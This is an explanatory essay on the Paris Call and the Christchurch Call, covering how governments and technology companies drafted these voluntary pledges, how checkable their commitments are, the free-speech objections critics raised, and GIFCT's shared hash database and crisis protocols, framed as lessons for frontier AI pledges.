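# The Christchurch Call and the Paris Call: what companies did under joint pledges with governments, and what this suggests for frontier AI

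## The two pledges and the events that led to them

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace and the Christchurch Call are public pledges that governments and technology companies made together. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018. It covers cyberattacks and the security of digital products. Macron and Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, launched the Christchurch Call at a meeting of leaders and companies in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a Christchurch mosque. It covers terrorist and violent extremist content online.

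Both pledges are voluntary public promises with no legal force, no penalty for breach and no court to interpret them. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have since made similar promises, notably at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two earlier pledges are several years older, so there is more history to examine.

### The cyberattacks of 2017 and the Paris Call

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that the world needed a "Digital Geneva Convention". The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, and Smith wanted binding rules to protect them from state hacking in peacetime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposed that governments refrain from attacking private companies and critical infrastructure, and that they report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling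 them. An independent body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which states were responsible. The technology industry would act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland", defending customers everywhere and helping no government to attack anyone. The plan would bind states by law but let companies adopt principles of their own.

Two attacks within five months made the proposal look less abstract. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (malicious software that locks files and demands payment), hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). England's health service declared a major incident the same afternoon. NotPetya followed in June. It did most of its damage in Ukraine but also cost the Danish shipping company Maersk some $300 million, according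 to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Russia denied responsibility, as VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* records. In a case close to the one Smith had warned about, NotPetya spread through a flaw in Microsoft's own software that had become public when tools belonging to the US National Security Agency leaked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018).

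States already had a forum for agreeing on rules, the Groups of Governmental Experts that the United Nations convened from 2004. These were small panels of state-appointed specialists who worked by consensus. Three of them produced reports, and the 2013 report affirmed that international law applies to states' use of digital technology. The fifth group, with 25 members, had to explain how the law applies, but it collapsed on 23 June 2017 over three points. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists these as the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts, the right to self-defence, and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

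The US delegate, Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position*, accused the holdouts of believing their states could act in cyberspace without limits. Cuba's delegate argued that writing self-defence into the text would legitimise cyber war. Russia and China also objected, according to *Back to Square One?*, a commentary from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. Months after the main negotiation between states stalled, observers still disagreed about whether a deal had been within reach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review*, some blamed Cuba for refusing at the last minute, when about 95 percent of the report was settled, while others thought the positions had been irreconcilable from the start.

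It had also left out the companies. In *ICTs in the Context of International Peace and Security*, Mueller (2017) reported on a conference that the UN's disarmament research institute held that October. Kerstin Vignard, who had advised four of the five expert groups, said the process was closed and without records, and that neither the private sector nor most states took part. She said governments still saw international security as a matter for governments alone, although in practice they could not manage cyber threats without companies. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, made a similar point and added that fewer than a quarter of the UN's members had ever sat in a group.

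Macron presented the Paris Call a year later at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The text, published by the French Foreign Ministry, sets out nine broad aims, from protecting elections to discouraging "hacking back", in which a private victim of a cyberattack breaks into the attacker's systems in return. The preamble affirms that the UN Charter "in its entirety" and international humanitarian law apply in cyberspace. The Charter includes the right to self-defence, so the supporters endorsed two of the three points on which the UN experts had split. They could do so because the objectors did not join. Russia and China did not sign, and neither did the United States, although its own delegate had argued for such language at the UN.

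Some supporters hailed the Paris Call as a possible framework for a digital Geneva Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *France Calls for Global Cybersecurity*. It covered the same subject as Smith's proposal but contained no binding rules and created no body to investigate attacks.

Sources differ on how many companies and other organisations supported the Paris Call at launch, though they largely agree on the number of governments. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* gives 370 signatories, including 51 governments, more than 200 companies and business associations, and almost 100 non-governmental organisations. Macron also spoke of more than 370. The Arms Control Association also gives 51 governments, but just over 130 companies and 90 universities and non-governmental organisations, or about 270 supporters in all. The Council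 of Europe's figures are nearly the same. The companies included Google, Facebook and Samsung, as well as firms outside the technology industry such as Citigroup, Nestlé and Lufthansa.

### The Christchurch attack and the second call

On Friday 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch during prayers, killing 51 people and wounding another 40. He streamed the first 17 minutes on Facebook Live from a camera on his body. Shortly before the attack, he had asked users of 8chan, an anonymous message board, to spread his message. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021) cites other researchers' judgment that the video was as much the purpose of the attack as a record of it.

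Facebook published its own account within days, in two posts by company vice-presidents: *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and no viewer reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, when it had about 4,000 views. That was too late to contain it, because an 8chan user had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

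Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. Its systems blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload, but about 300,000, or roughly one in five, appeared on the site before the company took them down. Politicians and reporters widely repeated the figure of 4,000 views, which covers only the original video and not the copies.

Rosen explained why the software that looks for violent video had missed the live broadcast, and why copies were hard to detect. The software learns from thousands of examples, and very few videos of this kind existed. Making it more sensitive would have sent reviewers a large number of harmless video game streams. Platforms recognise copies of a known video by its hash, a short digital fingerprint, but a changed video can produce a fingerprint that no longer matches. Some people edited the footage to defeat the matching, but many more changed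 it unintentionally by filming a television with a phone or recording their own screen. Facebook eventually catalogued over 800 visually distinct versions and began to match the soundtrack instead.

Other platforms did no better. Ardern later said that YouTube received one upload of the video per second during the first day. Bromell reports that re-edited versions were still appearing on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube more than a month later, and that one version on YouTube had passed 770,000 views.

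The industry already had a voluntary scheme for countering terrorist material when this happened. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its members shared hashes of such material through a common database. Nine days after the attack, Microsoft's *A tragedy that calls for more than words* (2019) credited these tools with blocking more than a million uploads, but conceded that the public would also judge the industry by what it had failed to stop. Microsoft wanted a joint approach with governments and wrote that the industry could no longer avoid discussing its legal responsibilities.

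Ardern's first public position sounded like a step toward legislation. On 19 March, she said of the platforms, "They are the publisher. Not just the postman" (*Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's House Statement on Christchurch mosques terror attack*, 2019). By May she was proposing a softer approach, a "voluntary framework" for states and corporations, in her New York Times article *How To Stop The Next Christchurch Massacre*.

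Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May. *Christchurch Call to eliminate extremist online content* (Ardern, 2019) lists nine of the governments as attending the meeting, including France, New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the United Kingdom. Eight more, including Germany, India and Japan, gave their support without attending. The companies were Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. Google owns YouTube, so there were seven independent businesses. The United States, where most of them are based, was not on the list of governments.

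### Why governments wanted company signatures

Both calls use the word "supporter" for a government, company or other body that has endorsed the text. News reports and the companies often write "signatory", which can suggest a treaty. Unlike a state that joins a treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, a supporter takes on no duties under international law and can leave at any time.

"Multistakeholder", the other term that recurs around both pledges, means that governments, companies and civil society take part together. A charity can support the Paris Call on the same terms as a ministry, whereas in the Christchurch Call governments and companies make the commitments and civil society advises them.

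One reason to use a joint pledge instead of a law or treaty was that UN talks had shown the prospects for a cybersecurity treaty were poor. Microsoft gave another at the launch of the Paris Call. Armies also fight on land and at sea, it argued, but cyberspace consists of data centres, cables and laptops that private companies mostly build and often run. An agreement between states alone would leave out the people who repair the damage. Microsoft had an interest in making this argument, which earned it a place alongside governments, but its description of who owns the equipment is fair.

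New Zealand's censorship office banned possession of the video within three days, but the ban had no force abroad. "We can't fix the proliferation of violent content online by ourselves," Ardern wrote. In Paris she added that regulation alone would not solve the problem, and that governments needed the companies' technical skill to find ways of stopping uploads (*Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call opening statement*, 2019). A pledge was also faster than legislation. The Call was adopted two months after the attack, while a law on terrorist content that the European Commission had proposed in September 2018 was still a draft when the leaders met.

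McNamara (2026), in *Jacinda Ardern calls for stronger social media accountability in preventing online harm*, quotes Ardern recalling that for a brief moment New Zealand might have had "a little bit more power than the companies". She could obtain a pledge before that moment passed. Munro, in *Jacinda Ardern's Paris pitch a sign of tech giants' power*, argued when the summit opened that Ardern was trying to assemble a coalition of states to put pressure on a few firms, and that her need for one showed how strong those firms had become.

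Governments were pursuing legislation as well as pledges. In the speech that launched the Paris Call, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) said that the voluntary approach to terrorist content "has obvious limits". He backed the Commission's draft law, and warned companies that more regulation was inevitable and that they would be the first to suffer if it was badly designed. Six months later he co-hosted the launch of the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge on the same subject. The companies that signed in May 2019 therefore already had reason to expect legislation, so it is hard to tell whether a company's later actions were due to its promise or to the law it expected.

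The two texts also differ in how easily an outsider can check whether companies kept their promises. The Christchurch Call, which the French Foreign Ministry published as *The Christchurch Call to Action*, responds to one attack and gives governments and companies separate lists of things to do. Companies promised, for example, to act on the specific risk of livestreaming and to report regularly on the content they remove. An outsider can look for the new livestreaming rule or the published figures. The Paris Call has a single list of aims for every supporter, whether a defence ministry, a bank or a food company. Nestlé and the government of Japan, for example, both affirmed their willingness to help protect the "public core of the Internet". To check whether Nestlé kept that promise, an outsider would first have to work out what it required Nestlé to do.

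## How the texts were drafted and what they ask of companies

### Negotiating the Christchurch Call

New Zealand officials began work on the Christchurch Call within ten days of the attack. According to Gorwa, in *The Politics of Platform Regulation*, the prime minister's department set out a work programme on 25 March 2019. Ardern and Macron spoke by phone on 29 March, and *France, New Zealand launch call to action on extremist online content*, in The Irish Times, traces the joint appeal to that conversation. A technology summit that France was hosting in mid-May provided the venue and, in effect, the deadline.

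Paul Ash, the diplomat who led the drafting, had advised Ardern to seek a voluntary agreement. New Zealand had long argued for a free and open internet, and Ash told Gorwa that it could not suddenly reverse its position. "We don't have a big stick," he told a journalist, and officials doubted that such a small market could enforce tough rules on companies that might leave.

Microsoft's Brad Smith reached the drafters early, contacting Ardern directly and flying to New Zealand after the attack. In a Microsoft blog post after the shootings, he proposed expanding GIFCT and creating a "major event" protocol, under which companies would run a joint virtual command centre during an attack. Both ideas have close counterparts in the final text. Companies promise to coordinate, "for instance by investing in and expanding the GIFCT", and governments and companies together promise a rapid response process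 that may need "a shared crisis protocol". Microsoft was a minor host of users' posts and videos, but Gorwa regards Smith as one of the people who did most to shape the policy.

Ash's team had a draft by mid-April. Later that month they took it to California and negotiated it with the policy chiefs and general counsels of five large companies, among them Nick Clegg of Facebook, Kent Walker of Google, David Zapolski of Amazon and Smith. Several rounds of revision followed in the two weeks before the text went to Paris. Companies advised on what was technically feasible and desirable, and international lawyers advised on whether the Call might affect customary law. Governments that New Zealand hoped to recruit also commented, including the United States, which did not sign at the launch.

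Ardern dealt with the chief executives herself. Emails that New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released in *Official Information Act request relating to the previous Prime Minister's correspondence* (2023) show that she spoke to Sundar Pichai of Google in April and Susan Wojcicki of YouTube in early May. Facebook arranged a call with Mark Zuckerberg for 11 May, four days before the summit. On 14 May Wojcicki wrote to thank Ardern for asking YouTube to sign and confirmed that it had signed.

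These emails are mostly about scheduling, so they show Ardern's access to the companies but not what the companies wanted changed. When a member of the public asked for the drafting records, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (2020) withheld portions, partly to protect negotiations and other parties' commercial positions, so it is hard to trace a particular phrase to a particular company. Officials did explain, in an annotated version of the text that Gorwa quotes, that the governments' own promises came first because they wanted technology companies to see "a genuinely cooperative effort".

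### Civil society and the advisory network

Badiei (2024) recalls in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* that governments negotiated the Christchurch Call bilaterally with companies, and consulted civil society groups only when the text was final and the governments would accept no changes.

One partial exception was Jordan Carter, then head of InternetNZ, a New Zealand non-profit that works on internet policy, who joined an informal advisory group in early April. In *Reporting back*, Carter describes commenting on drafts and passing other groups' concerns to the drafters. According to Gorwa, Carter had known Ardern through the Labour Party and had once shared a house with her. Groups without such connections had to wait to see the text. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, complained that the organisers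 refused to share it until the last minute and that the few civil society organisations with a copy did not pass it on.

On 14 May about forty people from research, civil liberties and anti-terrorism organisations met Ardern in Paris at Voices for Action. Access Now (2019), a digital rights organisation that took part, reports that participants had received the text two working days earlier, and that the organisers wanted their views on how to carry out the Call, not on its wording. Ardern reportedly held the meeting over French objections. At the summit the next day two civil society observers, Carter and Salwa Toko of the French Digital Council, sat at the table but could not speak. Carter found this uncomfortable, although Ardern raised some of the groups' points.

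Carter was frustrated by the exclusion but thought it happened because New Zealand had put the Call together in only six weeks. But the companies negotiated the text in that time, so the drafters must also have judged that they needed the companies' agreement more than the critics'.

New Zealand and France created the Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN) to correct the omission, and announced it at the United Nations in September 2019. By May 2020 it had 44 representatives, according to Bromell, whose backgrounds included human rights, digital rights, counter-radicalisation and support for victims. CCAN could advise supporters on carrying out their promises, and it later evaluated them, but it was formed too late to influence the Call's wording.

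### How far Microsoft shaped the Paris Call

Less is known about who wrote the Paris Call. In a Q&A published for the launch, *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018), French officials said they had consulted other governments, mainly European ones, as well as technology companies and non-governmental organisations, to find "the main points on which we can all agree". They did not name any company.

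Press reports differed on the companies' role in the Paris Call. Fortune (2018) described an initiative that the French government organised and that Alphabet and Microsoft reportedly backed, while The Hans India (2018) presented it as a joint appeal by France and American technology companies. In its launch-day statement, Microsoft said it was proud to be a signatory but did not claim to have helped draft the text.

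The Paris Call leaves out the binding rules and the investigating body in Smith's "Digital Geneva Convention". It also doesn't ask governments to stop stockpiling software flaws, though its preamble encourages all actors to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. The French government also insisted that states "must remain at the forefront" on questions of international peace and security.

Microsoft had campaigned on the subject for almost two years, so it probably helped put the issue on Macron's agenda. There is no comparable evidence that it wrote the Paris Call, which omits its most demanding proposals for governments. Microsoft's influence on the Christchurch Call is better documented, even though that pledge was further from its main business.

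### The 25 commitments in the Christchurch Call

The Christchurch text published by the French Foreign Ministry contains 25 commitments. Five bind governments (politically, not legally), seven bind "online service providers" and thirteen are joint.

Governments promise to counter the causes of violent extremism through education and by fighting inequality, and to enforce their existing laws on terrorist content. They will encourage news media to apply ethical standards when depicting attacks, and support industry standards for such reporting. They will also "consider appropriate action", which may include regulation. In *Two Calls for Tech Regulation*, a commentary published three days after the summit, Douek (2019) found these pledges "very vague and broad". In annotations that Gorwa quotes, the drafters explain that "appropriate action" covers everything from voluntary frameworks to "black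 letter law", so companies that endorsed the Call had no assurance that governments would not legislate.

The joint commitments cover research, new detection tools, help for smaller platforms, cooperation with police, crisis response, human rights and the role of civil society. Some are hardly promises. In one, supporters affirm their willingness to keep working together, and in another they "acknowledge" that they may wish to tackle other harmful content later. Shared responsibility also makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for failure. If the supporters had never built a crisis protocol, for example, each government and company could have blamed the others.

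The seven company commitments are more specific. The table sorts them by whether an outsider could show, using only public information, that a company had broken its promise.

| What companies promised | What would count as evidence of a breach | Could an outsider show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take "transparent, specific measures" to prevent the upload and spread of terrorist and violent extremist content, including its immediate and permanent removal | The company has no such measures | Rarely |
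| Publish their rules on this content, the consequences of sharing it and their procedures for removing it | The published rules omit these points | Yes |
| Enforce the rules consistently with human rights, give this content priority, close accounts "where appropriate" and offer efficient appeals | Users have no way to appeal | Only for appeals |
| Take "immediate, effective measures" against the risk from livestreaming, including identifying content for real-time review | The company changes nothing | Only for complete inaction |
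| Report regularly on the quantity and nature of the content they detect and remove | The company publishes no figures, or no method | Yes |
| Review algorithms that may steer users towards this content or amplify it, and make changes where this happens | Internal records show no review, or a problem that the company left alone | No |
| Coordinate across the industry, for instance through GIFCT | The company refuses every form of cooperation | Rarely |

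Only two of the seven pass the test outright. The promise to prevent uploads, which is closest to the purpose of the Call, does badly because companies promised only measures "seeking to" prevent them. According to Douek, a researcher found copies of the Christchurch video on Facebook and Instagram the day after the summit. This was embarrassing for Facebook, which owns both, but didn't prove a breach, because a company can take serious measures and still miss copies.

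Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter also issued a joint statement with a nine-point plan. The plan could have turned the Call's commitments into measurable steps, but Douek judged it as vague as the Call. The plan's headings included "enhancing technology" and "combating hate and bigotry".

### Public reporting and the review of algorithms

The commitments on reporting and on algorithms appear next to each other in the text, but they differ sharply in how far outsiders can check them.

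The companies agreed that the figures in their reports would be "measurable and supported by clear methodology". Anyone can check on a company's website whether it has published a report, what it counted and how, and a company that publishes nothing has plainly broken its promise. But the wording is loose. "Regular" could mean every month or every two years. Each company decides for itself what counts as terrorist and violent extremist content, so two companies' totals may not be comparable. A count of removals also doesn't show how much the company missed.

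Outsiders cannot see a review of algorithms unless the company chooses to describe it. The company also judges whether its own systems amplify extremist content, and it has to make changes only if it finds that they do. Reporting on this work is optional. The measures "may include" mechanisms for reporting, which must not compromise trade secrets or make the company's practices less effective "through unnecessary disclosure". The text does not say who decides which disclosures are unnecessary. A joint commitment to redirect users away from extremist content relies on "trusted information sharing" about algorithms, which suggests confidential exchanges rather than publication.

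Ardern seems to have accepted this limit from the start. On the morning of the summit, she and the King of Jordan hosted a round table with technology companies. One of her questions, as Carter summarises it, was how outsiders could examine the effects of algorithms without companies necessarily having to reveal proprietary information. The concern was reasonable, because publishing every detail of a ranking system would help a company's competitors and might help extremists evade its controls. But the Call does not provide for an independent reviewer, who could have inspected the systems in confidence and published only the conclusions.

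Soon after the summit, an article in The Conversation pointed out that companies had promised openness about their community standards but not about their algorithms or business models. A group of 55 investment funds, together worth $3.3 trillion, had offered to hold the companies to account. The article questioned how the funds could judge progress without more access to the algorithms.

### The nine principles of the Paris Call

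The text of the Paris Call, as the French foreign ministry published it, has nine principles. In paraphrase, the aims are to:

1. prevent and recover from malicious cyber activities that cause significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm to people and critical infrastructure;
2. prevent intentional and substantial damage to the "public core" of the internet, the shared systems that keep it running;
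3. strengthen defences against foreign interference in elections through cyberattacks;
4. prevent the theft of intellectual property by digital means for commercial advantage;
5. develop ways to prevent the spread of malicious software and practices;
6. strengthen the security of digital products and services throughout their lifecycle and supply chain;
7. support better "cyber hygiene", meaning basic security habits, for everyone;
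8. take steps to prevent companies and other non-state actors from hacking back;
9. promote international norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

The words that introduce the Paris Call's nine principles weaken all of them. Supporters "affirm our willingness to work together" in existing organisations, to help one another and to carry out cooperative measures towards these aims. This wording applies to every principle in the Paris Call, while the Christchurch Call uses almost the same wording in only one of its 25 commitments, near the end. The Government of Canada's *Paris Call* (2020) describes the undertaking a little more firmly, saying that supporters "commit to working together to adopt responsible behaviour", but also calls the principles a non-binding declaration.

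The text also does not divide the work between states and companies. The preamble recognises "the responsibilities of key private sector actors" but does not list them. Most companies would have to do little to follow some of the principles, and the one on intellectual property mainly protects them. Three principles more directly affect what companies make, sell or do.

Product security matters most to software and hardware makers because it concerns their ordinary business. The French government explained that companies must keep products secure for a sufficient part of their lifecycle and that "security by default" must become the norm, but neither requirement is in the nine principles. Supporters are willing to cooperate to "strengthen" security, but the principles set no baseline, minimum support period or target. A company that fixed a few more flaws than the year before could say that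 it had complied, and a serious flaw in one of its products would not prove otherwise.

The principle on hacking back comes closest to a rule of conduct. French officials wrote that offensive activities by private actors, which carry a risk of escalation, "must be prohibited". Under the agreed wording, which is milder and narrower, supporters will work together to "take steps" against hacking back by private actors "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". This does not seem to cover a company that attacks a target on behalf of a government. A government could act on the principle by passing a law, and a company could do so by publicly renouncing the practice. If a supporter did hack back, outsiders would probably struggle to find out, since attackers usually hide their identity.

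Supporters are willing to "develop ways" to prevent the proliferation of malicious tools, but they do not promise to stop making, buying or selling them. The text covers tools "intended to cause harm", so a company that sells software for breaking into phones could argue that it intends its product for police work. Governments that keep undisclosed software flaws for their own intelligence agencies could make a similar argument.

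An outsider could tell whether a company had broken two of the Christchurch Call's company commitments, but none of the Paris Call's nine principles can be checked this way. An outsider can find evidence that a Paris Call supporter did something useful, such as publishing guidance or joining a working group. It is much harder to imagine evidence that a supporter broke the pledge, because supporters pledged only that they were willing to cooperate, and a company that did nothing could still be willing.

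### What both texts leave out

Neither text defines the main harm it addresses. The Christchurch Call has no definition of terrorist and violent extremist content, and the Paris Call describes how serious the worst cyberattacks are but not what makes an activity "malicious".

Neither call sets a deadline for results. The Christchurch Call describes the removal of content and the measures on livestreaming as "immediate", but it doesn't specify a number of hours or days. The only dates in the Paris Call are for two forums in 2019 where supporters agreed to reconvene.

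Neither text assigns an organisation to collect reports from supporters. Companies that joined the Christchurch Call publish their own figures, which the Paris Call does not require. France's choice was deliberate. Its officials wrote that they did not want "a complex system or bureaucracy" to monitor the results, and preferred to take stock with supporters after a year. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* later recommended a liaison hub and concrete goals for each of the Paris Call's working groups.

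Neither text has a rule for removing a supporter. A company that ignored its promises could stay on the list and keep the good publicity unless the organisers improvised a way to remove it.

The drafters could have included terms like those in laws from the same period. Australia's parliament passed an act on "abhorrent violent material" on 4 April 2019, less than three weeks after the attack. Gorwa reports that companies that fail to remove such material "expeditiously" face fines of up to 10 million Australian dollars or 10 percent of annual turnover, and their executives could go to prison. Germany's 2017 law, as the Dangerous Speech Project describes it, refers to 22 provisions of the penal code, gives companies 24 hours to remove evidently illegal content and sets fines of up to 50 million euros.

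Leaving out terms like these made both pledges easier to sign but harder to enforce. Dozens of governments and hundreds of companies would probably not have endorsed the Paris Call if it had included them, and New Zealand could not have agreed on them with its partners in six weeks.

### Does the wording encourage the removal of lawful speech?

Many civil society groups thought the vagueness of the Christchurch Call was itself dangerous. If companies pledge to eliminate an undefined category of content, they may remove lawful material to be safe, and governments may stretch the category to cover their critics. Access Now gave the example of Jordan, one of the Call's first supporters, where the authorities had prosecuted journalists under terrorism laws for critical reporting.

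Access Now also objected that "online service providers" could include telecommunications companies and the operators of the internet's address system, and that the Call relied too heavily on upload filters, software that blocks material before anyone sees it. In a joint statement coordinated by InternetNZ, members of civil society asked for upload filters to be excluded, partly because the software cannot judge context, and the same video may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a crime in another. Bromell notes that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court have relied on online material of this kind as evidence.

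The Internet Governance Project was more worried about who decides what speech is removed. It argued that citizens of a liberal democracy can challenge direct government censorship in court, but that when governments press companies to remove speech under the companies' own terms of service, the result is "government action without the constraints of law".

Defenders of the Call can point to its text, which says that all action must be consistent with human rights and with a free, open and secure internet, and that companies must offer an appeal against both removals and blocked uploads. The commitment on uploads refers to "social media and similar content-sharing services", which is narrower than critics feared, and New Zealand assured them that the Call would not apply to internet infrastructure or encryption. Access Now welcomed the human rights language and considered the Call more measured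 than either the Australian law or the European Union's draft regulation.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can also point to its lack of penalties. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Beyond the Christchurch Call* (2019) cites Douek's argument that the Australian law encourages companies to remove too much content to avoid liability. A company that faces no fine for leaving a borderline video online has less reason to delete it, though it may still do so to please a government or avoid bad publicity.

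These replies answer only part of the objection. The human rights clauses are as general as the rest of the text, and a company cannot easily show that it has removed only terrorist content when the term has no agreed definition. The right to appeal is a more practical protection, and outsiders can check whether it exists. But to use it, users have to know that a company has blocked their post and why. Douek quotes the digital rights advocate Emma Llansó's finding that companies did not tell users when a match in GIFCT's shared database had led to a removal. Users could appeal to the platform, but they had no procedure for removing a mistaken entry from the database, so the entry could keep blocking the same material on other companies' services.

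## Shared databases and crisis response after the Christchurch Call

Under the Christchurch Call, companies promised to coordinate through bodies such as GIFCT, and this promise led to their most concrete actions. They turned GIFCT into a separate organisation, enlarged its database of hashes and set up a procedure for responding to attacks.

### GIFCT as a separate organisation

From 2017 GIFCT was a consortium run by its member companies. On 23 September 2019 the companies met Ardern and Macron during the UN General Assembly in New York and announced that GIFCT would become independent, with an executive director and its own technology, counterterrorism and operations teams. GIFCT (2019) presented the change as a way of carrying out the Call. By the end of the year GIFCT had registered as a non-profit in the United States, according to its *Our Work Continues*.

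GIFCT was "independent" of any single company, but not of the industry. An Operating Board of companies governs it, and *Four months on from the Christchurch Call, small signs of meaningful change* (Braae, 2019) noted that week that the companies continued to pay for it. Governments and civil society groups sit on a committee that advises the board. The United States joined this committee although it had not endorsed the Call, so it could advise on the companies' work without taking on any of the Call's commitments.

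According to Scoop's *Progress made on eliminating terrorist content online*, Ardern told the meeting that GIFCT had also expanded its mission from terrorist content to include violent extremist content. The database had originally held only images and videos from groups on the UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, so it excluded material from gunmen who acted alone, like the one in Christchurch.

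### A protocol for governments and platforms

At the same meeting, governments and companies launched the Call's own crisis response protocol. According to Scoop's *Christchurch Call*, Ardern described it as a shared understanding of exactly whom to contact after an attack, and said New Zealand had been "left scrambling" in March to have the video removed. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, calls the protocol the first overarching attempt to establish what counts as a crisis, what each sector should do and how everyone should communicate.

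The Call's protocol connects governments with platforms. GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol, announced the same day, let companies alert one another and share hashes of an attacker's footage. The European Union has a third protocol, which by October 2022 it had used only once, after a terrorist murdered the French teacher Samuel Paty. With several protocols covering the same emergencies, officials could easily duplicate work or assume that somebody else was doing it. New Zealand therefore led a study of the gaps and overlaps, published as GIFCT's *Crisis Response Protocols* (2022). *How NZ responds to online crises*, from the Department of Internal Affairs, describes the country's own three-level process, which connects to all three protocols.

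Ardern said in September that the Call's protocol was ready for immediate use. Companies, officials and civil society groups first rehearsed it that December at a two-day workshop in Wellington, which Google's *YouTube's Ongoing Commitment to the Christchurch Call* describes as a stress test.

On 9 October 2019, before the rehearsal took place, a gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby. He streamed the attack on Twitch, a live video service that Amazon owns. GIFCT activated its Content Incident Protocol for the first time (GIFCT, 2019). VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response to the Halle terrorist* judged that both large and small platforms had dealt with the video promptly, and that it circulated widely only on fringe sites with little or no moderation. Many people congratulated the companies on stopping another Christchurch. But Douek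 (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, pointed out that outsiders could not verify what the companies' figures meant.

### How companies share hashes

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* explains how a hash travels from one company to another:

1. A member company finds terrorist or violent extremist content on its service. It makes a hash of the content, which nobody can turn back into the original image or video.
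2. The company checks the content against GIFCT's taxonomy, which sets out the categories that qualify. If the content fits, the company adds the hash to the database with a label, but without any information about the user who posted it.
3. A user uploads something to a second member's service. That service makes a hash of the upload and compares it with those in the database.
4. If the hashes match, the second company flags the upload for human review. It then decides under its own rules whether to remove the content or leave it online.

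GIFCT does not remove content, and adding an entry to the database does not delete anything on another company's service. Each member decides how far to use the database, and members mainly apply it to what users post. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it, including Facebook, YouTube, Dropbox and Zoom.

GIFCT has expanded the taxonomy as new attacks have occurred. In 2019 it added footage recorded or streamed by attackers, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and propaganda that carries a group's branding. The taxonomy no longer relies on a single official list. Companies can label content by the group behind it, the type of behaviour it shows or the attack it comes from.

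### Why edited copies escape

The simplest type of hash identifies only exact copies of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so exact matching misses a video that someone has trimmed by one second or saved in another format.

Platforms therefore use "perceptual" hashes, which describe roughly what a picture looks like. A basic version shrinks the picture to a small grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than the average. Saving the picture in another format changes few squares, so the software can count two hashes as a match if they differ in only a few places. Cropping the picture, flipping it or filming it on a television screen can change too many squares for the copy to match. A company can set its software to accept larger differences, but the software will then also match more pictures unrelated to the attack.

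For this reason a database needs many hashes for a single video. At the end of 2025, GIFCT's database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item. The items were about 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files.

About 13 percent of the hashes carried a label for a particular attack. The largest group, 119,764 hashes, was linked to the attack in Udaipur, India, where attackers released a video of a killing in June 2022. Christchurch followed with 90,772, then Buffalo in New York State with 46,280 and Halle with 32,258. The Christchurch figure suggests how much material companies have had to catalogue from one broadcast, but it does not measure how many uploads the database stopped or how many copies got through.

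Most of the database is unrelated to these attacks. About 92 percent of the hashes had a label for a type of behaviour, and three-quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts. A company can recognise a livestreamed murder fairly easily, but to tell whether a video glorifies terrorism or reports on it, the company often needs context that a hash does not record.

### Who declares an incident

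GIFCT's members also exchange information during attacks. They did so for 113 incidents of offline violence in 2025, and GIFCT formally activated its Incident Response Framework for 14 of them. When GIFCT activates the framework, it alerts members that the attack poses a heightened threat to their services, and they are entitled to extra support.

The framework began with the Content Incident Protocol and gained two lower levels in 2021. In September 2025 GIFCT (2025) replaced all of these with three new types of activation, which it does not rank by severity:

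- A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker or accomplice has produced content about the attack, such as a livestream. Members can then add hashes of this material to the database.
- A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but produced no footage or other media as part of the attack. Members can compare what they know about the attacker's activity on different services.
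- An Incident Advisory covers events that are still unclear or have no obvious end. GIFCT can change it to another type as more facts emerge.

GIFCT can declare a Perpetrator Content Incident only after a formal decision by its Operating Board and, as needed, its executive director. It then informs its members and the governments concerned. The companies therefore decide when the emergency procedure begins, even though the Call describes crisis response as a joint task for companies and governments.

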